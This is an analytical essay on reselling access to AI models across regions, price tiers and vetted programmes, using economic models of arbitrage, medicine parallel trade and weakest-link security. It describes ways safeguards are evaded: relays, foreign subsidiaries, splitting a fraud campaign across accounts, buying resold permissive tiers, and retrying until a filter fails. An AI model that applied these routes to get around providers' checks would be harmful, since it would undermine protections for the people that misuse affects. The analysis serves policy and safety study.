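# Resale of AI model access across regions and tiers, and whether the weakest safeguard prevails

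## How does access to the same AI model differ by region, price tier and vetting?

Most of the strongest AI models are sold as a service, so customers can use them without getting a copy. The terms offered by providers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, depend on the buyer. People and firms from some countries are not allowed to buy access at all. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, while software companies pay by use. A few customers whom the provider has vetted get a stronger model, or the ordinary model with fewer blocks on what it will answer. Each set of terms is an access tier. Buyers with good terms can resell access to people with worse ones, and a market has grown up for this. Resale tends to narrow gaps in price. It is much less clear whether it also narrows gaps in protection against misuse, so that anyone determined enough faces only the weakest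 safeguards on offer.

In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), a Claude subscriber described passing a review with a Chinese passport and later losing access anyway. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Because Claude is still available to other people, a person in this position who wants to keep using it would naturally look for another way in, perhaps through a relay, which is a reseller's service that forwards customers' requests through accounts the reseller holds.

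Suppose a second person, a paying customer in Canada, asks Claude for code that breaks into a computer network and the answer is blocked. They may also look for another route. But the first person lost access because of who they were, so a route that solves their problem may do nothing for a customer whose answer was blocked because of what they asked.

### What stands between a request and an answer

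People reach a hosted model through an app, such as the ChatGPT website, or through an API, which lets software send requests to the model and bills by use. Either way, the request is tied to an account and goes to servers run by the provider or a cloud company it works with. Those servers check the account, run the model and return its output. Because the model stays on those servers, the provider keeps considerable control after release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list monitoring, rate limits, revoking access, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, has none of these powers over copies already downloaded.

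Some safeguards are built into the model, meaning that the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests or limit its answers. If the training worked, a model asked how to make a nerve agent will refuse without another system stepping in. Built-in safeguards are present wherever the model is used.

A filter is a separate system that checks requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions "real-time safeguards that may block or limit certain outputs", and adds that being blocked does not by itself mean the customer has broken a rule. A security tester who has a client's permission to attack its network can easily be blocked, because the filter checks the text of the request, not the contract that gives permission.

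Account-level safeguards (monitoring over time, bans and identity checks) depend on each account standing for one identifiable customer. If someone splits a fraud campaign into a hundred requests, such as one for a polite letter from a bank, one for a login page and one for a script that sends mail, each looks harmless. Only someone who can see all hundred under one account has much chance of recognising the campaign. Under its policy, Anthropic may then warn the customer, or slow, suspend or close the account. The same policy forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts and returning through a different account after a ban, either of which would undermine these safeguards.

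OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) makes much the same division between responsible training, real-time detection and monitoring after release. The difference between the last two matters most for resale, because a real-time filter can work from the text alone, while monitoring requires knowing whose text it is.

The effective safeguard level is the chance that these protections together stop a given person's harmful request on the route that person would choose. For example, if the safeguards on one route stop 95 of every 100 attempts at some harmful task and those on another stop 60, the effective level for a person who knows they can use either is 60%, because they would choose the second.

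Routes to the same model can differ in price, availability and how strictly filters treat the same request. What a reseller sells depends on which of these differences it exploits. If one route is cheaper, the reseller can sell access at a discount. If the buyer can't get the model directly, the reseller can sell access, possibly at a markup, and the buyer may well get the same filters as everyone else. Only a difference in filtering lets the reseller sell answers that a filter would have blocked on the buyer's own account.

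### Who can get the model at all

Differences in regional availability are the best documented, because providers publish lists of the places they support. OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports its API, and anywhere not listed is unsupported. As of June 2026, China, Hong Kong and Russia were missing from that list. They were also missing from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* in April, along with thirteen countries that OpenAI did support, including Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Nicaragua. Neither list includes reasons for the omissions.

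Providers can only roughly infer where a customer is. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may block or suspend accounts that are used, or offered to others, from an unsupported country, and it blocks customers whose payment method is from outside the supported list. Legitimate customers who travel to an unsupported country may also have trouble logging in there, and may keep seeing the error after they return home.

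Companies can also get around a regional restriction by incorporating elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from restricted regions were still reaching its services through foreign subsidiaries. It extended the ban to organisations controlled from those regions, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. For example, a firm in Singapore, a supported country, may not use Claude if a company headquartered in Beijing owns 60% of it.

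Anthropic justified the restriction by arguing that firms under Chinese control face laws that can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance their own models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Both concerns are about a firm in Shanghai getting the same answers as a firm in London, not less guarded ones. A regional restriction is therefore best thought of as an account-level safeguard. It works only as long as the provider knows who the customer is, and a person who gets around it has defeated a real protection even if every filter treats them like everyone else.

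The latest version of the rule took effect on 12 November 2026. It covers any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Some Russian outlets took this for a new ban on employees of Russian companies working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) corrected them, explaining that the rule dated from the year before. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) likewise described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Enforcement may have changed. Users reported new identity prompts on 11 November, but Anthropic had published no count of checks or closures by the 12th, as EconoTimes noted, so outsiders can't tell whether the reports reflect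 an increase in lost access that week or just more discussion of it.

Availability also differs between customers in the same country, depending on vetting. In April 2026 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.7 on general sale but released Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) treats this as a distinct kind of discrimination between customers. Providers could already give some customers slower service or fewer features on a shared model, but with a restricted tier they withhold a whole class of model. Besanson describes the arrangement by the gap in capability between the tiers and the degree to which partners have exclusive use of the upper one. The paper's concern is that businesses without access fall behind rivals who have it, and that competition among sellers of the ordinary model does not reduce those rivals'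 lead.

Ordinary customers got a different model from Mythos Preview, rather than a more heavily filtered version of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber seems to be a similar case. OpenAI released it to vetted security teams under its Trusted Access programme, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

These gaps can open and close within weeks, and the provider does not always control them. In mid-2026 OpenAI at first had to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the US government approved access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. About two weeks earlier, according to The Next Web, a government directive had taken Anthropic's most capable products off the market. Anthropic's Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Toh and Jain propose a permanent role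 for regulators, who would set the access tiers instead of developers and narrow access as a system's capability and potential for harm rise.

### What it costs

Prices differ between tiers because providers charge for them in different ways. Anthropic has one set of terms for individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans and another for commercial customers. A subscription is a flat fee with limits on use, while the API is metered, so which is cheaper depends on how much a customer uses the model. For example, if a hypothetical plan costs $20 a month and the API charges two cents for a typical request, the two cost the same at 1,000 requests a month (20 ÷ 0.02). A customer who sends 3,000 requests gets $60 worth of API access for $20, provided the plan's limits allow it, while a customer who sends 100 would pay only $2 through the API.

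Flat fees of this kind make sense when most subscribers use far less than they could, but not when someone pools the unused capacity and resells it. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale in general and specifically mentions "services that route requests through consumer subscriptions", which suggests that the company sees reselling unused subscription capacity as a real temptation.

There is little evidence on how prices differ between regions. Anthropic's help pages stated in July 2025 that "pricing, currency, and tax handling vary by region", but gave no amounts. This could mean price discrimination (charging different groups different prices for the same thing) or little more than differences in exchange rates and sales tax. If a customer in Germany pays more than one in Texas only because of value-added tax, Anthropic isn't charging Germans more, though a reseller might still profit from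 the difference.

### How strictly the filters work

On ordinary tiers, the written rules are much the same however customers get access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* incorporate the Usage Policy and regional policy that apply to everyone else, and the Usage Policy also covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. OpenAI has also moved towards uniform rules. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) records more service-specific guidance in January 2024, then a single set of policies for all products in October 2025.

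Filtering can differ between routes to the same model even when the same rules apply. OpenAI gives developers moderation tools to use with their own customers, so an app built on a GPT model may block things that the bare API would let through. A cloud platform can also run its own filters and decide which customers may adjust them. The usage policies list what customers may not do, but not how often a given request gets through on each route.

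The clearest documented difference in filtering is between ordinary and vetted customers. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which let customers in those fields apply for "adjusted safeguards". The first is meant for people like the security tester described earlier, whose request for working attack code may be blocked before approval but may go through on the same model afterwards. The adjustment covers certain sensitive uses in selected fields, and it does not permit the tester to attack a network without its owner's authorisation. However, the filter cannot detect whether someone other than the tester is using the approved account.

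Anthropic and OpenAI also make exceptions to their usage rules. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with government customers. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, each limited to the approved partner, use and conditions, and gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as examples. An exception doesn't necessarily come with a looser filter, but a customer who has one will usually want a model that doesn't block the permitted use.

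There is little evidence that filtering varies by region. Neither company's usage policy describes a filter setting that depends on the country, and some of the wording suggests that the rules are the same everywhere. Anthropic's "Universal Usage Standards" apply to all users, and it defines a minor as anyone under 18 regardless of jurisdiction. This is weak evidence that filtering is uniform, because a provider could tighten a filter in one country to satisfy a local law without changing its global policy. Settling the question would require sending the same requests from many countries and comparing the results.

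Resale between regions can weaken filters only if some regions have weaker filters than others. If Claude's filters are the same in Nairobi as in New York, access resold from one to the other keeps the same filters. Any protection lost must then be at the account level, because the provider no longer knows who is asking. The argument that resale weakens filters would then have to rest on tiers, where a vetted customer can get answers that an ordinary customer can't.

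## When does arbitrage make prices converge?

Resale across regions and tiers is a form of arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Suppose a sack of coffee costs $100 in country A and $60 in country B, and a reseller has a transaction cost of $15 to move one from B to A. That covers everything involved in the move, including freight, finding a supplier and a customer, and the risk that somebody doesn't pay. The reseller makes $25 a sack (100 − 60 − 15), which soon attracts other resellers. Their buying raises the price in B, and their selling lowers it in A.

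The law of one price describes where this process ends. Kyle, Allsbrook and Schulman (2008), in *Does Reimportation Reduce Price Differences for Prescription Drugs?*, give the usual version: identical tradable goods should cost the same everywhere, or differ by no more than the cost of transport. The bound follows from the reseller's profit. Write pA and pB for the two prices and t for the transaction cost per unit. Moving a unit from B to A earns pA − pB − t, so it pays only if pA − pB is greater than t. Moving one the other way pays only if pB − pA is greater than t. When neither trip pays,

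|pA − pB| ≤ t.

Prices therefore converge to within a band rather than becoming equal. Once the gap in coffee prices has shrunk from $40 to $15, nobody profits from moving another sack, so a gap of $15 or less can last indefinitely. Anything that makes resale more expensive or riskier widens the band.

The bound limits only the gap between the two prices, and their final levels depend on how much each price responds to resale. If every hundred sacks moved takes $1 off the price in A and adds $1 in B, resellers will move 1,250 sacks and the prices will settle at $87.50 and $72.50. If coffee is scarcer in B, so that every hundred sacks adds $3 there, resellers will move only 625 sacks and the prices will settle at $93.75 and $78.75. Most of the convergence then comes from the price in B rising. Arbitrage pulls prices towards the lowest one only if something holds that price in place, such as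 a government cap together with plentiful supply. In that case only A's price moves, falling to $75.

### When one seller sets both prices

Coffee has many sellers, but a firm that is the only source of a product can practise price discrimination only if there is a barrier to resale. Otherwise, customers who pay less can supply those who pay more. The barrier may be a law, a contract or distance. Airlines, for example, check passengers' names at boarding, so a holidaymaker can't sell a cheap ticket to a business traveller.

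Suppose a software firm can make extra copies at no cost. At a price of p dollars, 100 − p people in a rich country and 60 − p people in a poorer one buy a copy. If the firm can keep the countries apart, its best prices are $50 and $30, and it earns $3,400 (50 × 50 + 30 × 30). If customers can resell copies between the countries at no cost, the firm has to charge the same price in both. Its best single price is then $40, which is between the two old prices rather than at the lower one, and it earns $3,200 from 80 customers.

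A transaction cost lets the firm keep part of its original price gap. If reselling a copy costs $10, the firm earns the most, $3,350, by charging $45 and $35. No reseller can profit at those prices, so no resale takes place, but the threat of resale has still changed what everyone pays.

Now suppose the poorer country is poorer still, and only 40 − p people there buy at price p. Without resale, the firm charges $50 and $20 and earns $2,900. With free resale, the best single price that attracts customers in both countries is $35, which earns $2,450. The firm can earn $2,500 by charging $50 and selling only in the rich country, so it does that. Customers in the rich country still pay $50, twenty people in the poorer country lose the product, and the firm earns $400 less.

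Malueg and Schwartz (1994), in *Parallel Imports, Demand Dispersion, and International Price-Discrimination*, studied this outcome across a range of markets. Parallel imports are genuine goods that resellers bring into a country without the manufacturer's permission, and many people favour them as a way to undermine price discrimination. Malueg and Schwartz found that if demand differs enough between markets, a monopolist charging one price everywhere produces less total welfare than one that discriminates, because the single price leaves too many markets unserved. A single price does prevent goods from going to people who value them less than others who go without. At separate prices of $50 and $20, for example, someone in the rich country who would pay $45 goes without, while someone in the poorer country who would pay only $25 gets a copy.

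Governments sometimes protect the barrier for this reason. In Roy and Saggi's model in *Equilibrium parallel import policies and international market structure* (2011), a rich country whose demand is different enough from a poor country's forbids parallel imports so that its own firm will keep selling in the poor country. The poor country also likes this outcome best. *Parallel Imports and the Pricing of Pharmaceutical Products* (Ganslandt and Maskus, 2004) describes a real example. In 2003, members of the World Trade Organization agreed to let developing countries import generic versions of patented medicines in emergencies, on condition that those countries control re-export.

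A seller that stays in the cheap market may still raise the price there. Ganslandt and Maskus describe a model by the economist Paul Pecorino in which a drug company bargains with a foreign government over the price of a medicine. If resellers can bring the medicine back to the company's home market, a low foreign price costs the company more, so it bargains harder. The foreign price and the company's total profits both rise.

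### Medicines resold within Europe

Medicines are a good test of these ideas because the price gaps are large and the resale is legal. European Union law lets traders buy a medicine in one member state and sell it in another without the manufacturer's consent. Several southern European governments hold prices down, so traders can buy cheaply there. Sweden prohibited this trade until 1 January 1995, when it joined the Union and had to allow it.

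Ganslandt and Maskus first modeled a manufacturer whose medicine is expensive at home and subject to a price cap abroad. If resellers could import unlimited quantities, the manufacturer would lose all its home sales unless it cut its home price to the foreign price plus the trade cost. It would make that cut, and resellers would import nothing. In practice, resellers had trouble finding supplies and had to order stock before the manufacturer set its price. When imports are limited, the manufacturer earns more by accepting them and setting the most profitable price for its remaining customers.

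If home demand at price p is a − bp and resellers import X packs, the manufacturer faces demand of a − bp − X, and its best price is (a − X)/2b when production costs nothing. With a = 100 and b = 1, the price is $50 without imports and $40 with 20 imported packs. Suppose the foreign price is $20 and the trade cost, t, is $10 per pack. A single reseller would import 20 packs, because importing more would lower the price enough to reduce its profit. Three resellers would import 30 in total and push the price down to $35. The price approaches $30, the foreign price plus the trade cost, only as the number of resellers grows without limit. The simple bound therefore assumes that resellers compete hard and can get all the stock they want. If they are few or short of stock, the price gap can stay wider than t.

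Ganslandt and Maskus tracked Swedish prices of products based on the 50 best-selling active ingredients from January 1994 to September 1999. By 1998, parallel imports made up 6% of all pharmaceutical sales and 16% of sales of those ingredients. In a simple regression, competition from resellers appeared to have lowered manufacturers' prices by only 1.6%. But resellers go where prices are high, which makes their effect look smaller than it is. To correct for this, Ganslandt and Maskus predicted where resellers would enter from exchange rates, past sales and how long a product had been on the market, and used those predictions in place of actual entry. The estimated price cut rose to between 12% and 19%. Prices in Sweden had been about 21% away from those in Italy or Spain in 1994, so a cut of this size would have closed most of the gap for the products affected. However, no reseller had entered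 the market for about two thirds of the products.

The estimate is probably too high even for the products that resellers did enter. Granlund (2022), in *Direct and indirect savings from parallel imports in Sweden*, pointed out that exchange rates can affect Swedish prices even without resale. Some countries base their price caps on the Swedish price in euros, so when the krona strengthens, a manufacturer can cut its price in kronor without lowering those caps. An earlier paper by Granlund and a co-author, *EU Enlargement, Parallel Trade and Price Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (2016), found prices 19–22% lower for medicines that faced parallel imports. The 2022 study used past competition to predict present competition, covered all patented prescription medicines sold in Sweden between October 2002 and October 2007, and estimated a long-run price cut of 6%. The imports themselves were 9%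 cheaper than local packs. Altogether, resale reduced the cost of patented medicines by about 4%.

Granlund also compared this period with 2011–2017, when sellers could give pharmacies secret discounts. In those years, imports had list prices only 0.8% below those of local packs, and competition from resellers no longer had a detectable effect on local packs' list prices. Resellers were giving pharmacies discounts worth roughly 470 million kronor a year, so price competition had probably moved from list prices to discounts. When discounts are secret, published prices can make arbitrage look weaker than it is.

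Medicine prices across Europe as a whole showed little sign of converging. Kyle and colleagues collected prices for 1,023 medicines in 30 countries from 1993 to 2004. They compared changes within the European Union, where resale became more widespread after 1995, with changes in countries that did not allow it. About half of the prices were more than 50% away from the average for the same medicine, inside and outside the Union and in every period. The average gap within the Union was 43.6% in 1993–94 and 42.7% in 2000–04, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gaps shrank in most countries after 1995, but less in the Union than elsewhere.

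These results are compatible with a real effect in Sweden. The Swedish estimates cover medicines that resellers chose to import into one fairly expensive country, whereas Kyle and colleagues looked at every medicine in 36 categories. Only about 3% of their observations involved parallel trade, though their data include countries where it was illegal.

Legal resale still faced substantial obstacles. A reseller needed a separate licence for each dosage form, strength and country of origin, and often had to repackage the medicine in another language. Ganslandt and Maskus report that manufacturers also limited sales to foreign wholesalers, and that a European court ruled in 2000 that they could impose such quotas under certain conditions. Swedish pharmacies often found parallel imports out of stock.

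Many buyers also had little reason to look for a lower price. In much of the Union, patients paid the same contribution for an import as for a local pack, and pharmacists gained little from a cheaper supplier because their profits were regulated. A reseller with such customers has little reason to charge less than the local price, and can keep the difference. In the model in *Parallel trade and pharmaceutical prices* (Vandoros and Kanavos, 2014), resellers charge the local price in equilibrium, and the price of the local product does not change.

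Manufacturers could also make the goods less alike. *Strategic Responses to Parallel Trade* (Kyle, 2007) examined how manufacturers sold different versions in different countries, dropped some products and chose packaging that raised resellers' costs. If a company sells one strength of tablet in Spain and another in Sweden, a reseller can't simply move boxes between them. The law of one price applies to identical goods, and manufacturers have some control over whether their goods are identical.

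### Combining cheap versions into a dear one

A seller can also charge different prices without blocking resale by offering different versions. Liu (2020) explains in *Dealer* that a seller of machine-learning models would struggle to keep customers at their intended prices if everyone bought the same model. With a range of versions, customers sort themselves. A hobbyist buys the cheap version because it is good enough, while a bank pays for the accurate one. Reselling the hobbyist's version doesn't undercut the bank's unless buyers can combine several cheap copies into something as good as the expensive one. A price list is arbitrage-free if no such combination costs less than the version it replaces.

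Chen, Koutris and Kumar (2018), in *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace*, worked out exactly when this holds for one kind of product. A broker trains the best model it can and sells copies with random noise added to the model's parameters. Noisier copies are less accurate and cheaper. Let x be a copy's precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the noise, and let p(x) be its price. Chen and colleagues proved that the list is arbitrage-free if and only if the price never falls as precision rises and, for any two precisions,

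p(x₁ + x₂) ≤ p(x₁) + p(x₂).

The inequality comes from averaging. A suitably weighted average of two copies with precisions x₁ and x₂ and independent noise has precision x₁ + x₂, so a buyer can make that version for p(x₁) + p(x₂). Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing*, give an example with sales forecasts. A forecast with noise of variance 1 costs 500, and one with variance 2 costs 200. The average of two of the cheaper forecasts has variance 1, so the buyer gets the 500 version for 400. To prevent this, the seller has to lower the price of the better forecast to 400 or raise the price of the worse one to 250. The better forecast can still cost up to twice as much as the worse one, so the condition limits the price gap between versions but doesn't close it.

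Wu and colleagues argue that conditions like this are too weak in general, because a bundle can be a better buy than the expensive version without reproducing it. For example, a shopkeeper deciding whether to order another batch may need only a few rough forecasts rather than an exact one. They therefore require that, for every type of buyer, the value of the intended version minus its price be at least as great as the value of any bundle minus the bundle's price. Bundles can include several copies of the same version. The seller can't prevent this by limiting each customer to one copy, since buyers can open several accounts. A seller that could reliably tell its customers apart would have more freedom over prices.

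Buyers can also run one cheap AI model several times on the same problem. *Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets* describes a reseller who does this to undercut the price of a more capable model. It tested the idea with a smaller and a larger version of the model Qwen Coder on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and found that simple strategies could make a profit. Suppose a cheap model solves 30% of problems at 5 cents a try. If the tries are independent, three of them solve about 66% (1 − 0.7³) for at most 15 cents. A stronger model that solves 66% on the first try would be hard to sell for 40 cents. But the reseller has to know which try worked. Software tests can often show whether a bug fix works, but there may be no cheap way to tell which of three drafts of a legal opinion is right, or whether any of them is.

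## Does the reasoning about prices carry over to safeguards?

A gap in price attracts resellers because they can profit from it. A gap in safeguards might attract people with harmful aims in much the same way, since a request that one route blocks may get through on another. The argument that resale leaves only the weakest safeguards in force has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Routes to AI models differ in how often they stop the same harmful request.
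2. People with harmful aims prefer the route that is least likely to stop them.
3. Resale lets them use that route for less than success is worth to them.
4. Providers leave the permissive route open, and as permissive as before, when these people arrive.
5. Therefore, resale lowers the effective safeguard level for everyone to that of the most permissive route.

Routes do differ in strictness. Vetted customers can get answers that ordinary customers of the same company can't, although there is little sign that filters vary by region. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of defeating a leading model's safeguards varies more than a hundredfold between companies, so people refused by one model could try another. The other premises depend much more on who the person is, what they want and how providers react.

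### Choosing between routes

Suppose someone has a harmful aim, such as breaking into a company's network, that is worth V dollars to them. They can pursue it through several routes to an AI model. On each route, q is the model's capability, measured as the share of V that it can deliver if nothing blocks the request, and b is the probability that safeguards stop them. The route also has a price, p, and a personal access cost, c, which covers what this particular person would spend on finding the route, learning to use it and taking the risks involved. They choose the route with the highest value of

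(1 − b)qV − p − c,

or give up if every route is worth less than nothing.

Here are three routes with made-up numbers:

| Route | q | b | p | c | Value if V = $100 | Value if V = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official route | 1 | 0.9 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $40 |
| Resold permissive tier | 1 | 0.3 | $10 | $40 | $20 | $300 |
| Older open-weight model | 0.4 | 0 | $5 | $5 | $30 | $190 |

A person whose aim is worth $100 does best with the open-weight model. It can deliver only 40% of what they want, but nothing blocks them and the total cost is $10, so it is worth $30 (0.4 × 100 − 10). The resold tier is worth $20 (0.7 × 100 − 50). The official route is worth nothing, because it costs $10 and has a one-in-ten chance of success (0.1 × 100 − 10).

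If the aim is worth $500, the resold tier is clearly the better choice for this person. It stops them 30% of the time and the other route has no safeguards, but the resold model is much better. So people with harmful aims don't always prefer the route least likely to stop them, though they do if the routes are equally capable and equally costly to use.

With these numbers, nobody acts on an aim worth less than $25. People with aims worth between $25 and about $133 use the open-weight model, and people with aims worth more than that buy from the reseller. The $133 threshold is the value of V at which the two routes are worth the same, 0.4V − 10 = 0.7V − 50. The effective safeguard level is b on the route a person chooses, so it isn't the same for everyone. It is 0% for the person whose aim is worth $100 and 30% for the person whose aim is worth $500.

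Now suppose the resold tier becomes harder to reach, raising its access cost from $40 to $200. For the person with $500 at stake, it is now worth only $140 (0.7 × 500 − 210), so they switch to the open-weight model, which is still worth $190. Their effective safeguard level falls from 30% to 0%, but they are worse off because they can now expect to achieve only 40% of their aim instead of 70%. When routes differ in capability, (1 − b)q is a better guide to the danger than b alone. Someone with $1,000 at stake would still buy from the reseller, because the resold tier is worth $490 to them and the open-weight model is worth $390.

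The access cost varies from person to person, so two people with the same aim can choose differently on the same day. A fraud gang that already deals with resellers may face a cost of $40, while a newcomer who doesn't know which resellers to trust may face a cost of $200. If each has $500 at stake, the gang buys from the reseller and the newcomer downloads the open-weight model.

When two routes offer the same model at the same price, the comparison resembles the price bound. If the stricter route has block probability b₁ and access cost c₁, and the looser one has b₂ and c₂, a person moves to the looser route only if

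(b₁ − b₂)qV > c₂ − c₁.

A $15 gap in coffee prices is worth $15 a sack to every reseller, but a gap in safeguards is worth more to some people than to others. Switching from a route that blocks 90% of attempts to one that blocks 30% is worth $60 to someone who values success at $100, and $300 to someone who values it at $500. An extra access cost of $100 would therefore keep the first person on the stricter route but not the second.

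Access costs also affect how long people wait. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models groups that can't use a restricted AI model and try to get something comparable. They may steal a model, build one, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a rival's release. Each method succeeds at a constant yearly rate, and the rates add up because one success is enough. Commey assumes a combined rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, such as the many independent people who maintain widely used software. The average waits are then about 1.05 years for the adversaries (1 ÷ 0.95) and 1.43 years for the defenders (1 ÷ 0.70), so a restriction meant to slow the adversaries delays the defenders for longer. If intermediaries accounted for 0.30 of the adversaries' 0.95, closing that channel would lengthen their average wait to 1.54 years (1 ÷ 0.65), but they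 could still succeed by the other methods.

Commey treats separately opportunistic misusers, who would misuse a model if it were easy but have little ability to find a substitute. A restriction therefore stops nearly all of them. Even safeguards that an expert could remove from an open-weight model may deter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the many users who lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards and the highly motivated malicious actors who remain a concern.

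In the route-choice model, opportunists have a low V, a high c or both. Resale lowers c, which makes little difference to a state agency with several other routes, or to someone who wouldn't pay $10 for the answer. It matters most to people in between, who want the answer enough to pay a reseller but couldn't get anything as good on their own.

### How safeguards differ from prices

Coffee resellers change the price in both countries, but reselling model access does not automatically change the filter on either route. When people with harmful aims use resale to leave a strict route, they face different safeguards, but the filter on the strict route still blocks what it blocked before.

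Suppose people make 1,000 harmful requests through an official route that blocks 90% of them, so 100 get through. Then the people behind 600 of those requests move to a resold tier that blocks 30%. The official route now lets through 40 requests and the resold tier lets through 420, for a total of 460. The share blocked has fallen from 90% to 54%. The official filter still blocks 90% of the requests it receives, so testing it would not reveal the change. Its operator might even think the problem was shrinking, because fewer harmful requests now arrive.

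Most buyers have no use for a more permissive filter, whereas almost everyone would like to pay less. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network of resellers that illegally sell access to leading American models in China. A student in Shanghai who wants help with a programming assignment needs a model that is available there, so the resellers have no reason to pay extra for vetted access to serve that student. A reseller can therefore have thousands of customers without offering any of them a looser filter. We can infer little about the demand for permissive models from the large demand for cheap or available ones.

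A third difference makes safeguards more fragile than prices. Prices converge only when resale volume is high, as the example of the medicine resellers showed, but one success is enough to cause some harms. A person who gets working attack code through one resold account can pass it on to others, who then don't have to get past any safeguard. A resale market too small to visibly affect prices could still do serious damage.

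Repeated attempts make a safeguard easier to get past. If each try has an independent 90% chance of being stopped, someone who makes ten tries has a 65% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Closing the person's account after three tries cuts that chance to 27% (1 − 0.9³), provided they can't open another. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that catches one version of a request will often catch the next. Even so, a filter's block rate on single requests can overstate its protection against a persistent person, which is why the account-level safeguards behind it matter.

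Finally, buyers can see a price before they pay it, but they usually have to try a route to learn how permissive it is. Suppose the person with $500 at stake thinks there is an even chance that the reseller's "permissive" tier is an ordinary account that blocks 90% of attempts. The tier is then worth $150 to them on average (0.5 × 350 + 0.5 × 50 − 50), which is less than the $190 they would get from the open-weight model. Their doubts about the seller would therefore lead them to choose the open-weight model, even if the tier is exactly what the seller claims.

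### When does the lowest safeguard protect everyone?

The idea that a system is only as strong as its weakest part has a precise form in economics. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer examined how people's separate contributions combine into a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had usually assumed that the contributions simply add up. Hirshleifer considered two alternatives, in which the community gets only the largest contribution (the "best shot") or only the smallest (the "weakest link"). Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave the weakest-link rule as

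X = min xᵢ,

where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is the amount available to everyone.

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies these rules to the reliability of computer systems and illustrates them with a walled city. The wall's strength may depend on the total work everyone puts into it. If the wall's height varies, the city's safety depends on the lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

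AI safeguards resemble the uneven wall when one answer is enough to cause the harm, every route can supply that answer, and the person can easily use any route. Short, dangerous instructions that several models can give equally well could meet these conditions. The three routes in the table don't, because the one with no safeguards also has the weakest model. The person with $500 at stake faces a 30% chance of being blocked, even though the lowest block probability in the table is zero.

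Spam is closer to the case in which efforts add up, because the harm grows with the number of messages. Suppose spammers send half a million requests through each of two routes, and each route blocks half of them. If one route starts blocking 90%, the number that get through falls from 500,000 to 300,000, even though the lowest safeguard hasn't improved. That benefit shrinks if the spammers can move to the weaker route. The best-shot rule may apply to detection. If a would-be poisoner asks five companies' models for help and one company recognises the plan and calls the police, it may not matter that the other four missed it.

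The rule also affects how much protection each contributor chooses to provide. In Varian's weakest-link model, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful participant. Suppose three providers with equally capable models would like to block 80%, 90% and 95% of requests for a dangerous recipe, given what blocking costs them. If users can get the recipe from any of them, the two stricter providers gain nothing by blocking more than 80%, so they lower their rates to match. Any common level up to 80% is stable, because no provider can improve the result by blocking more on its own. Varian considers the highest of these levels the most likely, since all the participants prefer it.

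Varian also found that when participants' costs differ, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the highest cost in the group tends to rise. For example, if each provider has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lax, the chance that at least one is lax is 27% with three providers and 88% with twenty. This result supports the view that a growing market for AI will erode protection. But it applies only to providers whose models are good enough for the harmful task, because a lax provider with a poor model adds much less danger.

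On the other hand, the weakest-link rule can encourage people to do their part, because anyone who slacks off lowers the level for themselves too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with players who contributed in turn. As the theory predicted, free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. It's doubtful how far this result carries over to AI companies, because the players shared in the public good they contributed to, whereas most of the harm from a lax safeguard may fall on people with no connection to the company.

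Varian found that under the weakest-link rule, making participants liable for every failure doesn't generally produce the right level of care, and that a negligence rule works better. A court sets a standard, and participants who fall below it must pay for the losses they cause others, while those who meet it owe nothing. A participant who expects the others to meet the standard is then better off meeting it too. A standard for AI safeguards could work the same way, but only for providers within the court's jurisdiction.

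Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, studied a game that is closer to route choice. In their "weakest-target" game, an attacker always compromises the least protected participant and leaves everyone else unharmed. A participant can therefore avoid harm by having slightly more protection than somebody else. Suppose the least protected of several companies expects to lose $50, and one unit of protection costs $1. A company at the bottom with 10 units can avoid the loss by buying an eleventh, and then the next company has a reason to buy a twelfth. In almost all the settings they considered, participants spent more on protection than was best for the group.

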